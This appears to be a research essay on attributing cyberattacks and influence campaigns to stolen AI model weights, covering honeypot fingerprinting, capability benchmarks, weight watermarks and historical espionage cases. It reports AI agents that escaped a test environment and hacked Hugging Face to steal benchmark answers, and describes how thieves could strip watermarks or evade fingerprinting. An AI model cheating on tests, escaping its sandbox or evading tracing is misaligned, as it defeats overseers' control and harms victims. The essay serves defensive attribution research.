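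If the agent gives a believable model name, the procedure accepts it. Otherwise the analyst turns to the style of the writing, which the paper calls the model's accent. A program converts the agent's text into a list of numbers, f, that records how often short sequences occur in it. It has a similar list, or template, for each known model, and picks the model m with the highest value of

cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

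where Tₘ is the model's template and μ is a common centre. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. Subtracting μ removes much of what the models have in common, so that the comparison depends on their differences.

With 15 candidate models and two different traps, the full procedure identified the right model in 90% to 92% of cases, partly because some agents truthfully said which model they were. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the stated names became much less reliable, but the models' writing style still helped identify them. In the invented case earlier, the thief had trained the stolen model to give a different name, so an analyst would have to rely on its writing style, which the same training might have changed.

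The researchers also identified which of four harnesses the agent was using, with 92% accuracy. For instance, a decoy can withhold its reply and record how long the agent waits before disconnecting. Each such measurement rules out the harnesses that would have behaved differently.

Pasquini and colleagues also describe earlier work that correctly identified the model family in 98% of sessions using only the commands an agent typed on a honeypot. Those commands are closer to the evidence an ordinary victim has, but the work covered only seven families, with one model from each, and every session used the same kind of hacking exercise.

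Even a trap with a high success rate can lead to a wrong accusation. Suppose a trap with 90% accuracy points to a particular closed model, and its errors are spread evenly over the other 14 candidates. It would point to that model in 90% of the attacks that used it and in about 0.7% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 126. If one attack in 1,000 used that model, the odds after the match would still be nearly 8 to 1 against the attack having used it. In practice, errors probably fall more often on close relatives, such as an older model from the same company, which would lower the ratio for the models an analyst most needs to distinguish.

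This kind of test also chooses from a list of models for which it has templates. No outside defender could have had a template for OpenAI's prototype in July, so the test would have returned another model's name. The developer of an unreleased model could make a template from the original and share it, but it would first have to suspect that the model had been stolen.

The defender must also set the trap before the attack, and the attacker must interact with it. Pasquini and colleagues mention an AI hacking tool that recognised 97% of a set of publicly available honeypots when its instructions included specific clues, and 19% when they didn't. Defenders can learn more from an attacker's mistakes than from a trap. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent in one campaign because the attacker had accidentally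 exposed session logs and configuration files.

### Narrowing the field by ability

Models differ in capability as well as style. If only two models in the world can carry out a certain attack, anyone who sees it can rule out all the others. But this requires knowing what each model can do, which is difficult.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could exploit 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Each agent received a flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn it into a working attack. The researchers switched off the developers' safety filters. For the main results, they also switched off the standard defences that make such flaws harder to exploit, then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on.

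| Model | Attacks using the given flaw | Attacks using any flaw | Still worked with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The first column shows the main result, with 157, 120 and 54 successes for the three best models and 15 or fewer for the rest. The other two columns matter more for attribution. A real attacker can use any flaw that works, and the top two models are nearly equal when any flaw counts. Real targets usually have their defences on, and only three of the seven models had any success under that condition.

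More time would not necessarily help a weaker model. When the researchers allowed six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made little progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours.

The flaw an attack exploits might even help distinguish the two leading models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of the same flaws in testing, while Mythos Preview alone exploited another 56 and GPT-5.5 alone another 26. An attack on one of those 56 might therefore point to Mythos Preview, but each model attempted each task only once, and a second run would surely move some flaws from one group to another.

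An analyst must also consider how many attackers use each model. Mythos Preview found a way in about 20 times as often as GLM-5.1 (226 times versus 11). If 20 groups attack with GLM-5.1 for every one that has Mythos Preview, and all of them try the same range of undefended software, about half the break-ins will come from GLM-5.1. A single attack that needs several hard steps in a row is much stronger evidence of the more capable model, because the weaker model's chance of success shrinks with each step.

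Ruling out models one by one also overlooks the possibility that people carried out the attack without one. Expert hackers could do this work long before any model could. A mediocre group might have bought a working exploit or stolen one, as happened with hacking tools taken from the NSA.

### Would elimination have worked in July?

The incident required exploiting at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which appeared the day after OpenAI's announcement, reports that published tests had already led Epoch AI to expect that the best closed models could do this with their safeguards off. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol stood far above the earlier trend, and no open-weight model had reached their level.

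That would have been a good reason to doubt Hugging Face's second guess, an open-weight model, but it would not have led to the right answer. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post by the person who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, argues that the attack needed no more ability than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already known to have. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks that followed, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. On ability alone, an investigator in mid-July could have suspected models from several companies, not just the prototype.

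Hugging Face also had less evidence than Epoch AI did. The agents had used one of the unknown flaws to get out of OpenAI's test environment, and only OpenAI could see that step. A victim sees only the part of an operation that takes place on its own systems, so it may underestimate the attacker.

The agents' choice of data was probably a better clue than their methods. The only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face's later timeline treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. Few criminals would have a use for those answers, but they would help a model being tested, so the stolen files pointed towards organisations that run ExploitGym on their models. A spy service's choice of targets might likewise identify the service, but it would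 not show whose model the service was using.

### How long the field stays narrow

A target can identify the model by ruling out less capable ones only until other models catch up. British government testers and Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, placed the open-weight GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had come out four to seven months before it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trailed it by the same four to seven months, they would match it between August and November 2026. With the nine-month gap that Ahmed feared, they would match it in January 2027.

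Epoch AI warns against this sort of calculation. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol broke the previous trend, so the time open-weight models took to close earlier gaps may not predict how long they will take to close this one. Kimi K3's weak hacking results in July, more than three months after the Mythos announcement, suggested it would take longer.

An analyst has to compare an attack with the models that attackers could download at the time. If somebody discovers a May 2026 intrusion a year later, the same skills may by then be freely available, and the attack may look unremarkable even if no model that attackers could download in May 2026 was capable of it.

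The gap also limits how long a thief's attacks stand out. New closed models keep getting more capable, but a thief who copied one model has only that model and whatever further training can add to it. Once open-weight models reach the same level, the thief's attacks will look like everybody else's. Until then, an analyst still has to consider models that haven't been publicly tested, including any that the attacker's own country has built and kept secret. The model that attacked Hugging Face was also secret, although an American company had built it.

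### From the right model to a stolen copy

Even if the analyst correctly identifies the model as a closed one that only selected customers may use for hacking, the attacker could be one of those customers, someone who has broken into a customer's account, or a model that has escaped from a test. The analyst would need to consider these possibilities before a stolen copy.

Safety filters make it less likely that the attacker used an ordinary account. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5 and used their usual instructions, the filters stopped every attempt to build an exploit, 88% of them before the agent used any tools. A thief who has the weights can run the model without those filters, but someone with a good jailbreak may also get past them, so the target can't tell the two apart from the attack alone.

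A developer can tell from its own records which model ran an attack if the attacker used the developer's service. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity on its service in mid-September, investigated the accounts, closed them and warned the targets. It knew which model the group was using because the requests were arriving at its own servers. If the group had been running a stolen copy of Claude, the 30 organisations would have had only their own logs from which to identify the model.

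Those logs would still be useful if the victims shared them. A target like Hugging Face could send the developer a few hundred of the attacker's timestamped commands. If the hosted model wrote them, the provider's logs should contain the same commands from a few seconds earlier, along with the account that requested them. A match would rule out a stolen copy as the source of those commands. If the developer finds no match in complete records, and other evidence points strongly to its model, somebody is probably running the model elsewhere. As in disputes over distillation, though, the records are rarely complete.

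In the Hugging Face case, the agents were running in OpenAI's research systems, not on a customer's account. If someone had correctly guessed in mid-July that the model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had searched only its customers' requests, it would have found no trace of the attack. The obvious but wrong conclusion would have been that a thief had the weights.

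## Can text from an influence campaign be traced to a stolen model?

If a thief uses a stolen model for propaganda, an analyst has even less evidence than after a cyberattack, usually only posts or articles that people may have edited. Investigators have exposed several campaigns that used AI, but they often relied on evidence that a stolen model would not produce.

### How campaigns have come to light

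On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operations Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines.

The Russian group worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It used an invented person, Mia Clark, to run a fake research organisation whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. These employees wrote much of the organisation's published research themselves, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The group used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But it mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the group create campaign material with it, according to *OpenAI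 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Those reports revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. It used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of comments in English and Persian.

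An earlier case shows more clearly what people could find without access to the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to promote a website called the International Burke Institute. They wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of it. But anyone could have examined the website, where 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. Another article called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian, and Germans call that combination of parties the traffic-light coalition, so a machine had probably translated the article from a Slavic language. Fortune (2026) reports that the institute defended itself as a legitimate think tank and said that other people's use of its work did not prove cooperation with them.

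Outsiders exposed another AI-run operation without a provider's help. Tom's Hardware describes The Wire by Acutus, a news site with links to a political fundraising group associated with OpenAI. The site had published 94 articles using an automated system that drafted stories and sent bots under false names to ask real people for quotes. AI-detection software classed 69% of the articles as entirely machine-written and 28% as partly so. The site's publicly readable code also revealed the system that produced the stories.

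| Evidence | Source | Would it exist if the model were stolen? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Russian or Persian | provider logs | not at the provider |
| Reports to superiors | provider logs | not at the provider |
| Use of VPNs to reach ChatGPT | provider logs | no |
| Copied articles and odd translations | public website | yes |
| Groups of accounts promoting the same site | social media | yes |
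| Exposed site code | public website | yes, if the operators were careless |

Mistakes on a website, or fake accounts that a platform connects with each other, could still expose a thief. But the developer could no longer give early warning. Anthropic told reporters that it may see an operation on Claude while the operators are still building it, according to WDBO. In one Russian case described by the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. If the operators had used a stolen model, Meta would have had to start from its own data.

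### Good propaganda doesn't require a frontier model

Fluent writing is weak evidence of a stolen frontier model, because propagandists can get it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including influence operations. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and none used the stronger Fable or Mythos models except in one distillation case. Limited access to Fable and Mythos may partly explain this, but weaker models were evidently good enough for many operators.

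A large volume of text is also weak evidence of a stolen model. At the speed the Hugging Face user measured, sixteen chips running the open-weight Kimi K3 could generate about 250,000 comments of 50 tokens (about 37 words) every day. If, say, 90% of campaigns using a stolen frontier model and 80% of other campaigns using AI produce large amounts of fluent text, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1.

A campaign's success is also a poor guide to which model it used. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6 for severity and the Iranian one 4, the first high-impact campaigns the company had reported. But the Russian operation relied heavily on employees and false identities. The Iranian group's social media comments drew few likes or replies, while one outlet that ran its articles had nearly 2 million Facebook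 followers. The choice of outlet probably mattered more than which model polished the text.

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda, but treats its effect on public opinion as an open question. An analyst therefore can't infer a model's strength from a change in public opinion. To connect text with particular weights, the analyst needs something in the text that other models would be unlikely to produce.

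### Looking for the training order in published text

The test of training order, which relies on models memorizing late training data slightly better, also has two versions that need only text. Kuditipudi and colleagues based one on phrases that a model repeats from its training data. The developer indexes every run of eight tokens in the data and counts how many runs from the suspect text appear in each training batch. If the text came from the developer's model, later batches should have slightly more matches.

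The researchers tried this on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, using a 1.4-terabyte index. They say it requires several hundred thousand tokens, but in their results 640,000 were not enough. The table converts the token counts into 50-token comments, and its p-values are medians of ten trials.

| Tokens of text | Number of comments | p-value, original model | p-value after 10% more training |
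|---|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 12,800 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1.28 million | 25,600 | 0.025 | 0.26 |
| 6.4 million | 128,000 | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| 19.2 million | 384,000 | 0.0003 | 0.044 |

Kuditipudi and colleagues consider this version infeasible for short snippets such as social media posts. It wouldn't help much with the Iranian articles either. If they averaged 1,000 words, 100 of them would contain about 133,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount that gave a p-value of 0.025. The researchers suggest using it instead to estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from a developer's model.

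The other version needs far less text but much more computing. The developer goes back to a copy of its model saved shortly before the end of training. It repeats the last part several times with the same data in different random orders, which produces close siblings of the original. It then measures how probable the suspect text is under each model:

z = (L₀ − L̄) / s

L₀ is the logarithm of the text's probability under the original model. L̄ is the average of that logarithm across the retrained siblings, and s is the standard deviation of the siblings' values. If L₀ is −1,002, L̄ is −1,005 and s is 1, then z is 3. If chance values of z follow a bell curve, z would be at least 3 by chance in about one in 740 tests.

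With tiny models of 3 million weights, trained on simple stories, 320 tokens (six or seven comments) were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The researchers also used three existing versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, which its developer had trained on the same final 50 billion tokens in different orders. They took text from one version and used the other two as its siblings. With 640 tokens (about 13 comments), the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06.

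Those p-values depend on estimating a bell curve from only two siblings. Without that assumption, the result is much weaker, because the original would come first among three equally good models one time in three. To reach a p-value of 1 in 1,000 by ranking alone, a developer would need 999 siblings. Repeating the last 1% of training 999 times would cost about ten times as much as training the original. Ten siblings would be more realistic. They would cost about $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and the developer could reuse them for every suspicious text.

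A thief might still avoid being traced by training the stolen model further. In the experiment with tiny models, the test lost its power once the further training used 1% as many documents as the original training. Even 32,000 tokens of suspect text, or 640 comments, didn't restore it. Removing a frontier model's refusals would probably take a much smaller share of its original training, but nobody can tell from models this small how much further training would defeat the test on a frontier model.

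### A mark that stays in the weights

Developers have begun to mark their models' text, partly because the EU now requires it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method chosen for future Claude models. When several words would work equally well, a secret key and the preceding few words determine which one Claude uses, in place of an ordinary random number. Anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices fit it. The mark is weak in short passages. As with the marks against distillation, the developer's software adds it, so text from a stolen copy could lack it.

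te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, presented a method in August that puts the mark into the weights instead. It is designed for a developer that has lost its weights and can see only the thief's text. The method, called Watermarking of Experts or WoE, works only on models that, like Kimi K3, send each token through a few of their experts.

The developer uses a secret number to pick a random "green" quarter of the vocabulary and three experts in different layers of the model. The developer then trains only those experts, so that the model is more likely to choose a green token right after a token passes through any of them. At the usual strength, the developer aims to multiply the odds of a green token by about 20. In the two models that the researchers studied most closely, roughly a third of tokens passed through a secret expert.

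To check a text, the developer runs it through its own marked model and notes where the secret experts were active. The path of each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the same text should take nearly the same path. The developer counts the green tokens that follow those points and compares the count with what the model would have produced before marking:

Z = (H − Σμₜ) / √(Σμₜ(1 − μₜ))

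H is the number of green tokens found, and μₜ is the unmarked model's probability of choosing green at point t. Suppose there are 100 such points and μₜ is 25% at each. The developer would expect 25 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If 45 are green, Z is 4.6.

The researchers set the cut-off using four kinds of innocent text: human writing and output from the unmarked model, an unrelated model and a harmless derivative. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, WoE detected an average of 92.5% of marked 300-token texts across eight models with 7 billion to 141 billion weights. False positive rates on new innocent text were close to the target. Marking lowered the models' average benchmark scores by 0.4 percentage points, though programming scores fell by 1.8.

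For two of the models, the researchers also tested shorter texts and several ways a thief might weaken the mark. The figures are percentages of texts detected. Except in the rows for shorter texts, they come from the main test or from texts altered after it.

| Test | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copy, 300 tokens | 95.3 | 91.6 |
| Unaltered copy, 100 tokens | 53.8 | 48.6 |
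| Unaltered copy, 50 tokens | 32.7 | 25.1 |
| After 1,000 steps of further training | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| After another model rewrote the text | 34.9 | 57.0 |
| Text from a distilled student | 79.2 | 81.1 |

Further training did less damage to WoE than to two earlier marks, which dropped to between 17% and 39%. But the test lasted only 1,000 steps. If each step used as much text as the steps that planted the mark, the model was trained on at most about 4 million further tokens, and a state could train it on far more. Most of the damage came in the first 500 steps, which is encouraging for developers, but the mark might still disappear with longer training.

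A thief could also switch off every expert that might carry the mark. This reduced detection to below 1% but lowered the models' benchmark scores by five or six percentage points. A thief who also had the unmarked version could compare the two and find the three altered experts. In the hypothetical theft described earlier, the engineer copied the model from a backup. If that backup also held the unmarked version, marking the model would not have helped the developer.

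The analyst also doesn't know the thief's prompt. Each token's path through the model depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, so without the prompt the analyst may misjudge where the secret experts were active. This is likely to matter most for short comments, where the prompt may be longer than the comment.

### Most campaigns mix their sources

A platform could scan every account for the mark, but it would wrongly accuse many people. Suppose it has 300 tokens from each of a million accounts, 100 of which use a stolen model. WoE would flag about 93 of those 100 and about 10,000 others. The platform would do better to identify a group of connected accounts first and then test their writing together. Three hundred tokens is only about six comments, so even a small group should provide enough text if the model wrote all of it. The same comment posted by a hundred accounts would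 count only once, since copies add no new word choices.

If the model wrote only part of the text, the analyst needs more text to detect the watermark. The number of extra green tokens grows with the amount of marked text, while random variation grows with the square root of the total. If only a third of the tokens are marked, the analyst needs nine times as much text to get the same Z, or 2,700 tokens instead of 300. If a tenth are marked, the analyst needs 30,000 tokens, which is about 600 comments.

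Some campaigns publish text that their operators didn't write. A test of the Burke Institute's articles would mostly have examined the writing of academics whose work the site copied, and the Russian group in Latin America published research by its unsuspecting employees. An analyst would do better to test text that the operators probably generated by machine, such as the comments promoting the articles.

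Translation can preserve a mark or remove it. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that Russian operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit their material. If a person wrote an article in Russian and a stolen model translated it into Spanish, the mark would be present throughout, because the model chose every Spanish word. If the stolen model wrote the Russian version and another program translated it, the mark would probably be lost. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different stages. In that case, the test can identify only the model that chose the final wording, which might not be the stolen one.

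Editing has a similar effect, because when a model only corrects the grammar in a person's article, almost all the words remain the person's and few can carry a mark. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, so the amount of detectable text would depend on how much ChatGPT rewrote. The training-order tests have the same weakness, because human writing contains no trace of the order of a model's training data.

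### A customer, a distiller or a thief?

Even a perfect match with a marked model would not prove theft. If the developer sells access to that model, text that paying customers generate with it also carries the WoE mark. The developer could search its own records for a match, as it could after a cyberattack, but edited posts would be harder to find than commands.

Distillation is an equally serious problem. The students in the experiment learned the mark from 40,000 answers of 512 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in all. Their teacher represented a stolen copy, but a company could train a student in the same way on answers bought from the official service. For OLMoE, an unaltered copy was only about 1.2 times as likely to test positive as a distilled student. A copy that had been trained further was less likely to test positive than the student.

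Using two marks might help rule out customers as the source of a text. Text from a hosted Claude could carry both Anthropic's word-selection mark and a mark in the weights, while a thief's text would carry only the mark in the weights. Te Lintelo and colleagues did not test this combination. Editing might remove one mark before the other, and a distilled student model might learn one better than the other, so finding only the mark in the weights would not prove that the text came from a stolen model.

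A developer could get stronger evidence by planting a different mark in each version of its model. Te Lintelo and colleagues tried three secret numbers on every model they tested, and each produced a usable mark. If the version with a particular mark never left the company's research servers, no customer could have used it or bought its answers. Text with that mark would therefore point to a stolen copy, an insider or unauthorised access. The developer would have to check that one version's mark doesn't trigger the test for another. The method also wouldn't help if the thief took the version customers use.

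Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, stored more precise information in the weights themselves. Their forensic mark holds 128 bits, enough to record the time and data centre a copy came from. They recovered it without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens, but did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. An analyst can't read the mark from posts or articles, but if somebody obtained the thief's copy, the mark could identify the server the weights leaked from.

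## How were earlier thefts of secrets inferred from their effects?

Thefts of other kinds of secrets provide the best record of how people infer a theft from its effects. In several older cases, investigators or historians later learned what had happened, so we can compare their findings with what analysts believed at the time.

### Germany kept trusting Enigma

In the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels scrambled each letter. Sender and receiver set the wheels from a secret list of daily keys. From 1941 the British could read much of the German navy's Enigma traffic, including orders telling U-boats where to go. The Germans did not know about the codebreaking, but they noticed that convoys kept avoiding their submarines and that Allied ships and planes appeared at remote places where U-boats had arranged to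 meet.

In a 1943 note quoted by the site Weapons and Warfare, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, found it disquieting that the Allies had suspected U-boats in exactly the area where the boats had sent no radio messages for several days. This was a good clue that the Allies were reading German messages, because they could take bearings on a vessel's radio signals only when it transmitted. Ludwig Stummel, his new head of naval communications, maintained that repeated and thorough investigations had shown the Enigma cipher to be unbreakable. By June, Dönitz was telling the Japanese ambassador that a new Allied direction-finding system explained the U-boat losses.

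The Germans also blamed radar, according to an American history reproduced by ibiblio. Both explanations were hard to dismiss because they were partly right. Radar and direction-finding helped sink U-boats, and by May 1943 the Allies had enough anti-submarine forces for a general offensive in the Atlantic. German losses would probably have risen that spring even if Enigma had been secure.

Another explanation was that the Allies had captured machines and key lists. The history blog Chris Intel Corner (2014) notes that the Germans accepted that some had been captured, but expected the danger to pass when new settings took effect. The codebreaking departments of the army, navy, air force and high command disagreed about whether an enemy could also break Enigma by analysis. According to the American history, the countermeasures of 1943 and 1944 seem designed to guard against the use of captured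 material rather than codebreaking.

If the Allies had only captured a key list, their success should have ended when the list expired. When it didn't, capture became a worse explanation, but radar could still explain the success, so the Germans did not have to conclude that the cipher machine itself was insecure.

The Germans might have learned more by comparing sinkings before and after a change to the cipher. In February 1942 their navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a harder version of Enigma, and the British could not read most of that traffic until December. But the United States had just entered the war, and U-boats were sinking poorly protected ships off its coast. Sinkings would have risen even without the new cipher, so the comparison would have been hard to interpret.

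The Allies also supplied false explanations. When decrypted messages gave the route of a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the British would send a reconnaissance plane to fly within sight of the convoy before they attacked. The ships' crews would then report that a plane had spotted them. Someone using a stolen model could take similar precautions, for example by attacking only targets that a published model could also have broken into.

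The Germans could have tested Enigma by using it to send a false order for a U-boat meeting and watching whether Allied forces came. The arrival of Allied bombers would have been strong evidence that the British were reading Enigma messages. If no one had come, that would have been weaker evidence that Enigma was secure, because the British often protected their source by not acting on a message.

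The Allies had better evidence than sinkings when one of their own ciphers was at risk, because they could read German messages. In January 1943, one such message told U-boats that British naval units had orders to patrol a spot where U-117 was due to refuel other U-boats. The American history treats that message as a sign that the Germans had broken a British cipher.

No inquiry ever settled the matter for Germany, which was still using Enigma when it surrendered. The codebreaking became widely known only in 1974.

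### The Soviet bomb arrived early

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the test on special filters, according to declassified records edited by Burr (2009). The dust triggered the detection network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

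With that record, one more alert was little evidence of a bomb but a good reason to collect more samples. The Air Force sent up more planes, and several laboratories analysed the dust. When atoms split, they leave a mixture of fragments that decay at different speeds, so the proportions in the mixture show how old it is. For example, if the quantity of one kind of fragment halves every 13 days, and it has fallen to a quarter of its original share relative to a long-lived kind, the explosion took place 26 days earlier.

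The Los Alamos laboratory found that most of the radioactivity was probably no more than a month old. The Air Force's specialists dated the explosion to between 27 and 30 August and concluded that the bomb had used plutonium, with a layer of uranium around the core. After being warned that the contaminated air would pass north of Scotland, the British flew their own planes into it and found the same traces. Their next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence.

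On 9 September 1949, the CIA's director could still tell President Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. Two weeks later, Truman announced that there was evidence of an atomic explosion but did not say what the evidence was (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949).

This success depended on preparation. The United States had begun organising the network in 1947, and it had been operating routinely only since the spring of 1949. Stalin, who wanted to keep the test secret, did not know the network existed.

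The forecasts were much worse than the detection. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946, CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, and they repeated this estimate five days before the test. According to Burr, they gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, when the Air Force already had its laboratory results.

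The main cause was the analysts' assumption that a shortage of good uranium ore limited the whole Soviet programme, as geological surveys from before the war had suggested there was little in the country. They had evidence against this assumption from late 1946, when a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, roughly 100 times the American rate of production. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of the calcium leaving for a Soviet uranium works.

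The analysts calculated that this was enough calcium to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they wrote that the Soviet Union appeared to be building two large reactors for making plutonium. But their estimate of Soviet reserves, about 2,700 tons including ore already processed, seemed too small for a project of that size, so they concluded that the project was going badly. By their own figures, the uranium would have lasted more than three and a half years at 60 tons a month, so the estimate gave them more reason to doubt a long programme than a first bomb. The estimate was also wrong, because the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

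The same assumption led the analysts to discount spying. They knew that some secrets had leaked. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet code clerk, had defected in Canada in September 1945 and revealed that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. But they judged that a shortage of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from spies or captured German scientists.

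The bomb came nearly four years earlier than forecast, but Burr estimates that theft saved only a year or two. Forecast error therefore accounts for between half and three-quarters of the gap. Somebody who trusted the forecast might have taken the whole gap as proof of a huge theft. Analysts could make the same mistake about a rival's AI model if they have underestimated its maker's chips or engineers.

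### How investigators found the spies

The radioactive dust showed that the Soviets had a plutonium bomb, but not how they had learned to build it. In October 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson asked the CIA's director why the Soviets would have hit on the best method "without a little assistance from some place or the other". The director credited the quality of Soviet science. Johnson's suspicion was correct, but he had little evidence for it. Competent physicists might have chosen the same method independently, especially since the Americans had published a good deal about their bomb after the war.

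The evidence of spying came from a separate investigation, which had started long before the test. Since 1939 the US Army had been collecting encrypted Soviet telegrams, and in 1943 it began trying to read them, in a project later called Venona. Soviet clerks encoded each message as numbers and then added random digits from a pad. Nobody can read such a message if each page of the pad is used only once, but the Soviets had issued some pages twice. If a and b are two coded messages and k is the page of digits added to both, subtracting one telegram from the other removes the page:

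(a + k) − (b + k) = a − b

The codebreakers could then look for pairs of messages that would produce that difference. They also had to reconstruct the codebook that turned words into numbers. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) describes how, in late 1946, an Army linguist named Meredith Gardner broke the part used for spelling out names. On 20 December he read part of a 1944 telegram that listed scientists working on the Manhattan Project.

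Other telegrams quoted a scientific paper supplied by an agent with the cover names REST and CHARLES. The FBI worked out that its author was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and then moved to the British nuclear research centre at Harwell. A memo by the codebreakers, AFSA (1950), dates the identification to August 1949, NSA's *Venona Story* to that summer, and Benson and Warner to September. Investigators thus identified Fuchs within weeks of the Soviet test, from messages about five years old.

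The Americans wanted to keep the codebreaking secret and did not use the telegrams in court, so the British needed other evidence to prosecute Fuchs. They questioned him, and he confessed on 24 January 1950. In his signed statement, reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he admits giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb's design and says he last passed on information in February or March 1949. Police arrested him on 2 February, and a court sentenced him on 1 March after a trial of less than two hours, according to History Today's *Atom Spy Klaus Fuchs Jailed*.

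Other suspects did not confess. Telegrams also identified Theodore Hall, a young physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government never prosecuted him, probably because it would have had to reveal the codebreaking, according to Benson and Warner. By then the secrecy had already failed. Kim Philby, a British liaison officer spying for Moscow, had learned by late September 1949 that investigators suspected Fuchs, and the Soviets began warning other agents the next month.

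The people who estimated Soviet nuclear progress were also cut off from the people hunting spies. CIA's *Procurement from FBI of Counterespionage Information Having Positive Intelligence Value* (1950) refers to an earlier memo about the atomic-energy committee's failure to receive such information. Evidence of stolen weights could just as easily be split between groups that don't share it.

### Two sets of copied hacking tools

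The closest parallels to stolen weights involve software. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the NSA, which security companies call the Equation Group. Security researchers later found that two Chinese hacking groups had been using versions of some of these tools before the leak.

Symantec's *Buckeye* covers the first case. On 31 March 2016, a group Symantec calls Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a program called Bemstour, which installed DoublePulsar, an NSA tool that gives an attacker a hidden way back into a computer. An hour later Buckeye used Bemstour on an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers didn't publish DoublePulsar until April 2017, so Buckeye could not have got it from their leak.

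The code also differed from the leaked version. It could attack newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the original developers might have added. Buckeye never used the NSA's control program for these tools, so it had probably obtained only a few of them. Symantec considered several explanations and found the most evidence that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from network traffic captured during an NSA attack. It found less evidence that Buckeye had raided a poorly protected NSA server or that an insider had leaked the tools.

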